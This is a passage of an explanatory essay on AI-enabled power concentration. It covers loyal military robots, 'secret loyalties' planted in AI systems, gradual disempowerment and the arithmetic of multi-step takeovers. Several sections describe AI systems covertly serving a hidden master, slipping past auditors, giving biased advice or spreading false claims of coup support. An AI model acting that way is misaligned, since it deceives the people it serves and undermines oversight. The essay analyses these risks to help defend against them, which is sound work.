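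A country could end up with such robots even if nobody was planning a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, an army buys them in a hurry because tensions with a rival are rising. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will obey an illegal order. In another example, a popular president demands AI officials that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Some human officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let the president go ahead.

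A president can do all of this in public. In Filan's AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that American law might already allow military robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief. He thinks this would violate the intention of the US Constitution, which limits the president's control over the armed forces, but he isn't confident that the text rules it out.

Davidson suggests that the loyal robots might need to make up only 10% of the army if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, just as a minority of human soldiers can win a coup when the rest expect it to succeed. A rule that seems neutral, such as telling military AI to stay out of domestic politics, could therefore favour whoever moved first.

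Machines loyal to one person might matter even more after a coup. Most of the fallen dictators in Svolik's count lost power to insiders. A ruler who replaced generals, guards and secret police with loyal machines would have far fewer insiders to fear, and could ignore a strike if machines did the strikers' jobs too. The ruler would still need people to maintain and update the machines, so a few engineers might become the new insiders unless AI could do that work too.

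Today's weapons are a long way from this. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human involvement. For decades, some ships have carried guns that can do this. But these guns are built to shoot down missiles and can't occupy a parliament, and people still load them, repair them and decide when to switch them on. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, so any count of them would be disputed.

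The US military wants more autonomous systems and is putting fewer people in charge of them. By early July 2026, Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced a new command to unite the military's drone operations (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A unified command may well fight better, but anyone attempting a coup would have fewer officers to win over. Forethought recommends dividing control so that nobody can direct enough military AI to stage a coup alone.

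The Pentagon has also looked for AI that rarely refuses. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the signed contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer told Biddle that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement hours later. There are innocent reasons to want fewer refusals. For example, a bomb disposal team has little use for a model that won't discuss explosives. But training a model to refuse less might also remove the refusals that would hinder a coup.

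### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users but covertly serves one person or a small group. Forethought thinks the person most likely to benefit is an executive at a leading AI developer. Once AI did most of the company's research, the executive could use one generation of systems to make the next one loyal too. The company would then sell its systems to the army, the ministries and the weapons manufacturers, each of which would believe it was still independent. The executive would take one large step inside the company, and the customers would carry out most of the remaining steps by installing the software.

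In its September ruling against Anthropic, a US federal court took seriously the possibility that a supplier might tamper with its AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. The case shows that a developer can treat some users differently without telling them, although critics found out quickly, and giving rivals worse answers is very different from helping someone seize a country.

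Davidson told Filan that a coup that relies on secretly loyal AI faces several obstacles. A company can't know what tests other people will invent. If anyone keeps a copy of the model, an auditor might find the secret loyalty five years later, perhaps before the plotter is ready to use it. A president who openly demands obedient AI doesn't run this risk.

Davidson also expects the military to use hundreds of AI systems for its hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than one general-purpose model that controls every drone directly. He expects contractors and military security staff to check the designs. A secret loyalty would have to survive in enough of these systems to be useful, and he thinks this might be impossible.

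Several suppliers might have to collude as well. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to seize a country, and he gives two reasons: soldiers loyal to the law operate the weapons, and armies buy from many companies. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle. The second would be much weaker if every manufacturer used the same developer's AI to design its products.

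The plotter also has to trust the AI. Filan argued that a system able to hide its loyalty from everyone else might also be hiding its own aims from the plotter. An executive who was 95% sure the AI was loyal would be taking a 5% chance of handing it the country, he said, and people who run AI companies already have comfortable lives, so they have less reason to take that risk. Davidson replied that the company might have much better tests than outsiders, and that if it was going to sell the model anyway, it had already accepted some of this risk. But he agreed that a plotter would probably need to get the AI into the army faster than other companies did, and that a company worried about losing control of its AI might hesitate to move that quickly.

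### Better AI than anyone else

A usurper could also benefit from exclusive access to the best AI. If everyone had equally good systems, opponents could use theirs to find weaknesses in the usurper's plans and organise resistance. Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs or a government takeover could leave fewer developers building the best AI. Within each developer, AI could replace the researchers who now need to use the most capable models, until only a few executives or officials had access.

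On its own, exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist seems more likely to make the steps easier than to remove them. A president who had it would still need somebody to carry out the strategy. Davidson thinks the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to work out how to get loyal AI into the army and the government.

There are two possible exceptions. Someone with far better hacking tools might take over or disable an army's automated weapons, but only if the army already depended on them. Or someone with automated factories might secretly build a private force, which normally takes so many people and so much time that others would notice. Davidson told Filan that a president could seize power this way without first installing loyal AI in existing institutions, but only if the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence turned out true.

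Open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones so closely that a usurper would have little time to build an army. But Forethought warns that if AI began to speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous difference in capability.

### One supplier, many institutions

All three routes are easier when many institutions depend on the same AI. A court, an army and a newspaper can have separate budgets, staff and legal powers, and still get most of their analysis from one company's model. The German states fell together in 1933 because one office could lawfully replace their leaders, but a shared AI supplier could bring down the institutions that depend on it without any legal authority over them.

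This could happen before any army has robots. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's military personnel use the same AI system for strategic advice. A group of officers hacks it and has it tell everyone at the same time that a coup has broad military support and has effectively succeeded. Past plotters had to capture a radio station and hope soldiers believed the broadcast, whereas these officers would be using an adviser the soldiers already trusted.

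The US military recently depended on one supplier. In September, while discussing the move away from Anthropic on classified systems, Emil Michael told reporters it had been a mistake that the Pentagon "was solely reliant on one model", according to Vincent. He worried mainly that the model might fall behind its competitors.

In December 2025, the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work intended for more than 3 million people. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. By the following July, it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August, and an official said it wanted to avoid depending on any one vendor (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

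An institution can have many AI users without depending heavily on the AI. The ChatGPT version on the portal is mainly for planning, policy, logistics and administration. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours' work on government systems, where the official couldn't build AI agents. Someone who secretly controlled Gemini in July could have given a lot of people at the Pentagon bad advice, but would not have gained command of any troops through the portal.

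How much it helps to buy AI from several suppliers depends on how the army combines their systems. Suppose a plotter has a 10% chance of corrupting each supplier, independently of the others. With one supplier, the plotter has a 10% chance of controlling all of the army's AI. With three, the chance of controlling all of it falls to 0.1%, but the chance of controlling at least one supplier's systems rises to 27%. If a tenth of the army can win while the rest stand by, giving each supplier its own part of the army could make a coup more likely.

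Having the suppliers check each other would be better. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down, and that each company could use its AI to look for secret loyalties in the other's. With the same invented numbers, a plotter would have a 1% chance of corrupting both systems but a 19% chance of corrupting at least one, and corrupting one might be enough to disable the robots when the country needed them. An army that fears invasion more than a coup might reasonably refuse this.

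A corrupted supplier also can't control institutions that don't use its systems. China is unlikely to run its army on American models, and Davidson expects China to develop its own powerful AI and sell it to other autocracies. One supplier might give a usurper control of most institutions in one country, and perhaps in allied countries that bought the same systems. Taking control of rival states would still require separate steps, unless the usurper's country was so far ahead in AI that it could overpower or outgrow them.

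### Courts and elections at human speed

A usurper with AI might also move faster than other institutions could respond. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar said that checks and balances have "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds" and may not work when AI does things much faster. Forethought suggests that an AI system could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day.

South Korea's assembly took less than three hours to vote against martial law, about as fast as a legislature can act. Judge Lin suspended the government's main measures against Anthropic within four weeks, which is quick for a court, but took another five months to rule on them. Elections may be years apart. If a usurper could replace officials, issue decrees and answer legal objections within hours, each judgment might concern a situation that no longer existed. Something similar happened on a small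 scale in the Anthropic dispute, where the Pentagon had replaced Claude for most classified work before the Washington court ruled. A win for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent the move.

AI can't speed up every step of a coup equally. An army has to order, test and deploy robots before anyone can use them in a coup, and in a democracy legislators normally have to approve the money. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials were still setting deadlines for organising the command two months after Hegseth announced it. The last step of an AI coup might take an afternoon, but the preparation could take years, and courts and legislatures would have their best chance of preventing the coup during that time. A war could shorten the preparation by giving the army a good reason to skip safeguards.

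### Keeping institutions independent

Legislatures and courts would be harder to outmanoeuvre if they had AI as good as the president's. Hadshar hopes several branches of government will have the best systems, and she thinks it matters a great deal how journalists and the Supreme Court get their information. Forethought wants developers to share strategic capabilities with the public where possible, and otherwise with auditors, employees and representatives of all political parties. It would restrict military capabilities much more tightly, but have several government bodies oversee them.

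Good AI could help a court reach a decision in an hour instead of a month. But the court would still need somebody to enforce the decision, so AI would do little good if every armed robot obeyed the president. The court would also need to get its AI from a different supplier than the president does, or at least have a way to check the AI's advice.

Another measure is to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. This would have helped in South Korea, where the constitution clearly required Yoon to accept the assembly's vote. It would have been much less useful in Germany, where judges regarded Hitler's government as legitimate, so an AI official that followed their reading of the law would have obeyed him. Orbán's government changed the law before using it, so most of its orders would have passed a legal check.

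Laws can also be too hard to break. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally, and Davidson agreed that this was a difficulty. Anyone who automates an army has to decide, at least implicitly, what it would do if California declared independence with wide public support but no legal right. Nobody knows what human soldiers would do, and that uncertainty may sometimes restrain both sides. Davidson suggested that military AI could act on its best prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule in good faith. The good-faith condition matters because the judges might be part of a coup.

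Audits mainly target secret loyalties. An auditor searches a model, its training data and ideally the code that produced it for hidden objectives. Forethought warns that auditors may fail if the company has much better AI than they do. Davidson proposes that companies deposit a copy of each model somewhere secure, so that people can test it again later with better methods. A digital fingerprint would show whether the deposited copy matched the one in use. The risk of later discovery might then deter an executive from installing a secret loyalty, but only if the executive expects auditors to still be free to publish what they find.

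Hadshar raised a more general objection with Qureshi, that each measure might reduce one risk while increasing another. For example, a well-meaning company might secretly give itself a way to deactivate its systems if the government tried to use them to seize power. Audits that prevented secret loyalties would also remove this check. Government oversight of AI companies makes a company coup harder, but it could give a president more control over the technology.

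The objection is weakest when neither the company nor the president controls the supervisors. An independent auditor who reports to the legislature as well as the president makes it harder for the company or the president to act secretly. A secret off-switch is a poor safeguard, because the public would have to trust whoever held it. Davidson said that employees shouldn't secretly alter a model even to prevent a coup, because that is so similar to installing a secret loyalty. A company could put its limits in a contract instead, but when Anthropic tried this, the Pentagon found other suppliers.

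Many of these measures depend on leaders who might prefer not to have them. Forethought accepts that a determined president or executive could remove some of the measures, but thinks they would still help, because some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Leaders also have a reason to agree on limits now if they don't know which of them will be strongest later.

### The case for a single project

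Some people would prefer fewer AI developers. When several companies or countries are racing, each has a reason to spend less time on safety. A single project could slow down without losing to a domestic competitor, spend more on safety, and concentrate on protecting one set of models from thieves. If only one organisation had the most dangerous capabilities, terrorists would have fewer places to get them. Konwinski opposes centralisation but concedes that it can seem reasonable to anyone who, like him, takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously.

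He argues that AI will be safer if more researchers can look for mistakes, and proposes an open research organisation funded by public and philanthropic money, with enough computing power to work at the frontier. This would give governments and courts more independent experts to consult. He admits the organisation could not match the budgets of the largest AI companies, so it would be a weak counterweight to them. It would also have to decide which discoveries were too dangerous to publish.

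Forethought acknowledges the advantages of a single project but thinks the risk of a coup counts against it. Nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to test its systems for secret loyalties, fewer people would have access to the best models, and the government and army would both depend on one supplier. The gain in safety might also be smaller than it looks, because a national project would end the race between American companies but not the race with China.

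Davidson is less opposed to a single project than this suggests. He told Filan that a carefully designed one could be safer than the present arrangement, in which little restrains AI companies or stops a president from demanding AI without safeguards. He would still prefer several regulated companies. If a government centralises AI, Forethought wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and several companies to sell access to its models. It also wants the project's senior officials to be able to restrain one another. Anyone trying to seize control of the project would then have to overcome several groups, although a president who could dismiss the officials at will would find this much easier.

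## Could a few people come to decide everything without a power grab?

Power could become concentrated without anyone seizing an institution if legislatures, courts and elections survived but stopped affecting what happens. Hadshar thinks this might happen because a few people become extremely rich, or because most people can no longer understand what is going on. The experts she consulted for 80,000 Hours disagree about whether these dangers matter more than power grabs. The worry about wealth is partly that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. It also applies within countries, where it starts with the value of ordinary people's work.

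### Why governments need their citizens

Governments depend on ordinary people for taxes, work and soldiers, which gives people some leverage even where they can't vote. Even a government that doesn't care about its citizens has a reason to educate them, because educated people produce more and pay more tax.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could end this dependence. Their argument has roughly five steps:

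1. Companies replace workers with cheaper AI. They stop hiring junior office staff, then lay off more senior people, and replace manual workers once robots are good enough.
2. Wages fall and profits rise, so governments get more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers.
3. Governments automate their own offices, police forces and armies.
4. Spending on schools and health no longer pays for itself, and strikes and mutinies no longer do much damage.
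5. Governments and large companies therefore have less reason to do what ordinary people want.

The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and poorer citizens than one would expect. Drago and Laine also give a much older example of technology changing whom rulers need. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Power and wealth became less concentrated with iron, which was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies.

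*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, makes a similar argument. It points out that people influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also without trying, because institutions can't function without them. The unintended influence is easy to overlook because no modern state has ever had to do without human workers.

In a democracy, people without jobs can still vote, so the argument also depends on elections constraining governments less than they do now. Elections might come too rarely to keep up with AI. A government that got most of its money from a few companies might be afraid to regulate them. Politicians might also ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. And a loyal AI workforce would still obey a government that ignored an election result.

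Votes would still matter. A party that promised to tax the AI companies could win, and it could then tax them if the officials and machines obeyed the law.

### Project Fortress and an election that changes little

Hadshar's fictional story for 80,000 Hours begins in 2029, when a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The US government responds by combining all American AI development in a classified programme called Project Fortress, under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

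By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with a rival, Paradox AI, because the combined company would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that blocking the merger would cause an economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, usually weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's models, hear that the merger is in the national interest. The president's proposal fails. By 2035 the American economy has tripled in size, and the two companies' executives effectively control the council.

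This case may still involve a power grab. The council's AI systems covertly favour Apex, and Hadshar doesn't say whether anyone at the company arranged this. If an executive did, most people would probably call it a power grab, even though the council kept meeting.

Hadshar gave Qureshi a different example, in which the United States keeps its elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, and biased AI systems from large technology companies do more and more of that work, so the candidates tend to approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, and whoever offers the best government handouts wins elections. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence public opinion on questions such as whether AI systems deserve rights.

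In both stories, Congress, the courts and the presidency keep their legal powers, but the people in charge don't need to capture them, because these institutions no longer get in their way. Someone who counted the institutions left to capture would miss this and conclude that total control was still a long way off. Dahl's method of tracing contested decisions would work a little better. It would show that the president tried to block the merger and failed, but it might not reveal anything wrong in the election story, where voters get the handouts they voted for.

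Asking what would happen if an institution refused to go along would be more informative. The presidency would still be a serious obstacle if the president could get an independent forecast and block the merger anyway, but not if nobody in the government could check the council's figures.

### When the economy, culture and the state weaken one another

If one part of society stopped serving people, the others might correct it, but Kulveit and colleagues think it could just as easily lead the others to stop serving people too. The state could redistribute the profits of automation, for example, and journalists could expose a government that neglected its citizens. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes. AI companies could similarly spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, get weaker regulation, and earn still higher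 profits.

Attempts to fix one problem can create another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people recover the money they lost to automation, but they become dependent on the government's payments and don't regain the leverage they had when it relied on their taxes. Likewise, a government that protects people from AI propaganda gains more control over what they read. Giving voters more power over the government would help limit that control, but it would also increase the rewards for manipulating voters.

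Kulveit and colleagues show that these effects are possible but don't measure their size. Their tobacco example is also partly encouraging, because many governments eventually restricted advertising and raised cigarette taxes, and smoking fell. Scientists, journalists and officials outside the industry made that possible. If AI systems from a few companies did most of these people's work, a similar campaign might be harder to win.

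### Interference with public understanding

People can only resist a loss of influence if they notice it, and Hadshar describes several things that might stop them from noticing. Companies and governments could keep their AI work secret, and events could move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. AI advisers might favour the companies that made them, even if nobody intended this. Someone with superior AI could also lobby each member of Congress individually, offering money and help with re-election. She considers this the least studied of the dangers and doubts that it would be enough to concentrate power without the others.

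Hadshar's interviewer found it hard to see why people would trust an AI system's account of the powerful. She replied that people believe plenty of what they read on the internet, and that they may need AI to keep up with the amount of information. If AI advice were obviously terrible, people might stop using it, so she worries more about advice that is only slightly biased.

The best experiments on AI persuasion suggest a real but limited danger. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. More than half of the effect on people's views had faded a month later.

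In another study that month, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a video advertisement. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by around ten points.

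These effects are large for political campaigning, but the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot and heard from only one side. In a real election, both sides could use chatbots, and most voters might ignore them. But a company whose AI already advised people on their health, work and money wouldn't have to compete for their attention. An experiment with one conversation can't show what years of slightly biased advice would do.

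### People or AI systems in control

The executives in the Project Fortress story get what they want, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that eventually nobody will. If AI makes faster and better business decisions than people, a company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments. Drago and Laine speculate that some boards might replace their chief executives with AI. A human executive who kept the job might still be unable to change the company's direction without ruining it.

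This would not be total concentration in Hadshar's sense, because no small group of people would be making the decisions. But she doesn't think there is a clean line between the two outcomes. The same forces could take power from everyone, or from everyone except a few people, and many scenarios involve some of both.

Competition may affect which of these happens. A company with no serious rivals can overrule its AI's most profitable advice and survive, while one of ten close competitors might not. Breaking up a monopoly could therefore take power from a few people while making it harder for any human to slow things down. The result also depends on whether the AI systems reliably do what their owners want, because if they don't, replacing the owners won't help much.

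### Evidence from oil states

Oil states are probably the best test we have of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each had the same autocrat from that decade on. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

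Eibl and Hertog think that rulers like Oman's provided more welfare because they faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and use drones to suppress it. Oman also shows that welfare isn't evidence of influence, because the sultan still made the decisions when Omanis got hospitals and schools.

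Norway has done much better. It gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, yet it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It already had a stable democracy and a competent civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

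Some political scientists doubt that oil makes countries less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to cause autocracy. They suggested that earlier studies had mistaken other differences between countries for an effect of oil. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to keep far more of the profits. If they are right, the harm depends on how much money reaches the government without passing through its citizens, as the labour argument would predict.

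Oil states can't show whether democracy would survive if AI left a government needing almost nobody, because their governments still need people. Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to teach, judge and fight. Even Equatorial Guinea needs human soldiers.

### Labour's share of income

Workers in the United States are receiving a smaller share of the economy's income, as we would expect if they were becoming less important to it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the share in businesses outside farming at 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter.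 Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

AI can't have caused most of this decline. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) summarises a speech in which the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said the share began to fall in 2001. That was long before companies had anything like today's AI. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from automation, from workers' weaker bargaining power, and from changes in how businesses record their income. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but we can't tell from the series how much.

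Workers also still receive about half of all income, and governments still depend heavily on taxing them. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, and by this measure the intelligence curse has hardly begun. They report that corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia got 75% of its revenue from oil. In the United States, income and payroll taxes on individuals bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, although some of that is tax on investments.

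These figures might give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, because the tasks that only people can do become more valuable. Wages then collapse before automation is complete. Workers could therefore be doing well shortly before they lose most of their bargaining power.

### Who would resist, and how much time would they have?

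Most powerful people would lose if a handful of others came to decide everything. Politicians, judges, landowners and the heads of ordinary companies all have influence to protect, and they have far more money and better connections than most people who might oppose a new elite. Hadshar treats this as a strong reason for hope. But these people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate while they still had something to bargain with. She imagines the leading AI organisations instead making a separate deal with each of them, giving them something valuable in return for not interfering.

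Qureshi objected that people who had fought for decades to win political power would not quietly give it up. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, and said AI might even help the majority coordinate and gain power. Voters could use that power to tax AI profits while governments still need people's work. A public fund like Norway's, or shares that each citizen owned, would probably protect voters' influence better than a monthly payment that the government could stop.

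Drago and Laine doubt that governments will redistribute enough. Many already have large debts, and each may fear that taxing AI heavily would put it behind its rivals. Drago and Laine also cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who found in *The Great Leveler* that large reductions in inequality have come from major wars, revolutions, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from peaceful politics. That is a good reason not to expect equality, but ordinary people could keep some influence in a very unequal society, as they do now.

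Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to expect more time. They think AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will adapt much more slowly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compared AI to electricity and the internet. All three also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

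If they are right, legislatures might have decades to respond instead of a few years. The extra time would help a great deal against a sudden concentration of wealth, but less against gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues don't assume any sudden jump in AI's abilities. A slow decline gives people longer to react, but it may never seem urgent in any particular year.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. This would make it easier for a journalist to check a government's forecasts or for a small company to compete with a large one. But it wouldn't restore the leverage people get from their work. If the government has equally good AI, a citizen's access to a good model doesn't make the government need that citizen's labour more.

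Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions need serious reforms even if change is slow. They value these institutions as a source of stability but criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. If the labour argument is even partly right, citizens should try to secure a lasting claim on the income from AI while strikes can still hurt a government.

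## How much should a long path lower the estimated risk?

Total concentration can't be more likely than any of the steps it requires. If a usurper has to seize a government, subdue its army and courts, and then dominate other states, each step is another chance to fail. But a long path lowers the risk far more in some cases than in others.

By the chain rule of probability, the chance of completing a path is the product of each step's chance given that all the earlier steps succeeded. For example, foreign governments would be very unlikely to submit to Washington as it is today, but they might be much more likely to submit if a dozen people had just seized Washington with superhuman AI, because whatever made the coup possible might also work abroad.

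### Five steps

Suppose a usurper has to complete five steps. The table gives the chance of completing each step, assuming the usurper has completed all the earlier ones. The numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Illustration | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steps are independent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| Each success helps with the next step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 15.1% |
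| The usurper may have a big AI lead | 50% | 58% | 68% | 77% | 83% | 12.6% |

If each step has an independent 50% chance of success, the usurper finishes about one time in thirty. The usurper is almost five times as likely to finish if each success improves the odds of the next step.

The AI example works differently. It assumes a 20% chance that the usurper has a lead in AI large enough to make every step 90% likely. Without the lead, every step is only 40% likely. Anyone who considered a single step in isolation would put it at 50% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4), exactly as in the coin-toss example. But the chance of completing all five is

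0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.4⁵ = 12.6%.

Each completed step here is evidence that the usurper has the lead, though it doesn't make the next step any easier. The chance of a lead rises from 20% at the start to 36% after one success and about 86% after four. A shared AI supplier could have a similar effect.

A longer path also lowers the risk less in this example. Going from five steps to ten cuts the coin-toss usurper's chance of success from 3.1% to 0.1%, but it cuts the chance for the usurper who may have an AI lead only from 12.6% to 7%. Almost all of that 7% comes from the possibility that the steps are not very hard.

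Success can also make later steps harder, for example if a coup drives away allies. If the chances of the five steps were 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the usurper would complete all five only 0.12% of the time. So multiplying the steps as if they were independent could give an estimate that is either too low or too high.

### How speed changes the odds

None of these examples includes time, but a slow usurper gives opponents more opportunities to undo the whole attempt. Suppose the usurper completes steps at an average rate of *c* a year, while wars, uprisings, disloyal allies and ill health together reverse the attempt at an average rate of *r* a year. If both rates are constant, the next event is a completed step with probability *c*/(*c* + *r*). The chance of completing *n* steps before a reversal is therefore

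(*c*/(*c* + *r*))ⁿ.

Suppose a takeover requires five steps and the reversal rate is 0.25 a year, so that an attempt making no progress would last four years on average. A usurper who completes one step a year has a 33% chance of finishing. At four steps a year, the chance is 74%, even though the number of steps is the same and the opponents are just as determined. At one step every four years, it is 3.1%. The speed of takeovers of single states has varied by more than a factor of ten, from nineteen months for Hitler to eighteen years in Venezuela.

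The usurper's chance of success depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If opponents also had good AI and could reverse the attempt four times as quickly, the fast usurper's chance would fall from 74% back to 33%. Giving courts and legislatures AI that helps them respond faster could therefore reduce the risk without adding steps to the path.

One slow step can also undo much of the advantage of speed. If the usurper completes four steps at a rate of four a year, but the last one is overcoming a nuclear-armed rival, which takes four years on average, the chance of finishing is 39%. The usurper might take the capital quickly and then spend most of the attempt waiting for that rival to give in.

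The formula also gives only the chance of completing all five steps, not of keeping control afterwards. If the reversal rate stayed at 0.25 a year, a usurper who completed them would have an 8% chance of keeping control for the next ten years. Their control would meet Hadshar's definition of total concentration for a while, but not Stead and Hobbs's.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. By the following March, Trump was through four of them. Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

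Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used this example to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone breaks an event into stages, multiplies their probabilities and gets a misleadingly small answer. He blames three mistakes:

- People estimate the later stages without imagining a world in which the earlier ones have succeeded. Even those who try usually don't change their minds enough, because it is hard to be surprised by something that hasn't happened.
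- They overlook other ways to reach the same outcome, so some of their stages may not be necessary.
- They avoid numbers close to 0% or 100%, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

It is easy to make all of these mistakes with the long-path argument. A sceptic could count the US Congress, the Supreme Court, fifty state governors and the eight other nuclear-armed states as sixty separate steps, and calculate that even with a 90% chance of success at each, a usurper would finish less than 0.2% of the time. But taking control of Germany's seventeen state governments in 1933 was closer to one step than seventeen. A usurper might also leave some of the sixty alone if they no longer decided anything important.

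One election is weak evidence against a method, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The difference between 25% and 74% is harder to excuse, since it suggests that Silver had badly misjudged how Trump would do in the last two stages after winning the first four. But the chain rule itself is sound. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative paths because one path was much more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter remembered that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

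The opposite mistake is to skip steps that the usurper needs, which is easy to do when the story is good. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked other forecasters about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Likewise, a detailed account of how a chief executive uses secretly loyal robots to take Washington and then the world may sound more plausible than the bare claim that someone will take over the world, even though every extra detail makes the account less likely to come true.

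Writing down the steps helps avoid both mistakes, as long as the forecaster also considers what the world would be like if the early steps had worked. Someone who thinks an AI-enabled coup in the United States is very unlikely should ask how it would have succeeded before estimating what comes next. If it succeeded because the plotters had far better AI than anyone else, that advantage might also help them a great deal against China, whereas a coup that succeeded because soldiers disliked Congress would give the winner little help there.

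### Several usurpers and several routes

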